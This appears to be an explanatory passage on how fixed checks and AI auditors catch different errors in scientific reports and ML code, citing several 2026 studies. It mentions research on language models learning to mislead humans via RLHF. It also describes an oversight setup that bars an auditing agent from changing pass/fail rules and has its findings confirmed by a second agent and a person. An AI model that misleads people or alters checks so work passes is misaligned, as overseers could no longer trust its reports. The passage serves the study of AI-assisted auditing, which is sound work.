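Fixed checks and AI reviewers can catch different errors. In a test on scientific reports, Dong's program for tracing numbers to their sources flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own records. It missed all 25 in which the report and records agreed but were both wrong. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

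Results on artificial errors may not carry over to real code. *scicode-lint* (2026) reports 97.7% accuracy on controlled tests but 62% on code from published papers, with another AI model judging whether the findings were valid. Controlled tests also need checking. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks human reviewers to confirm that each flaw inserted into an experiment's design is real and consequential. Dong found that some supposedly clean items contained defects that the auditor was right to flag.

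A reader of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post about Chandna and colleagues' work, asked the model Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code. Fable 5 found the truncated inputs and a few possible errors in the PPO code, but the reader had not checked those possible errors. Unlike someone doing a real audit, the reader already knew where at least one fault was, because the post had described the truncation.

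Wen and colleagues rely less on AI agents' ability to judge code by reading it. One agent chooses and runs checks but can't change their pass and fail rules. A second agent then reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it before it reaches the team training the model. With this process, the researchers traced 50 of the 61 problems to the responsible code.
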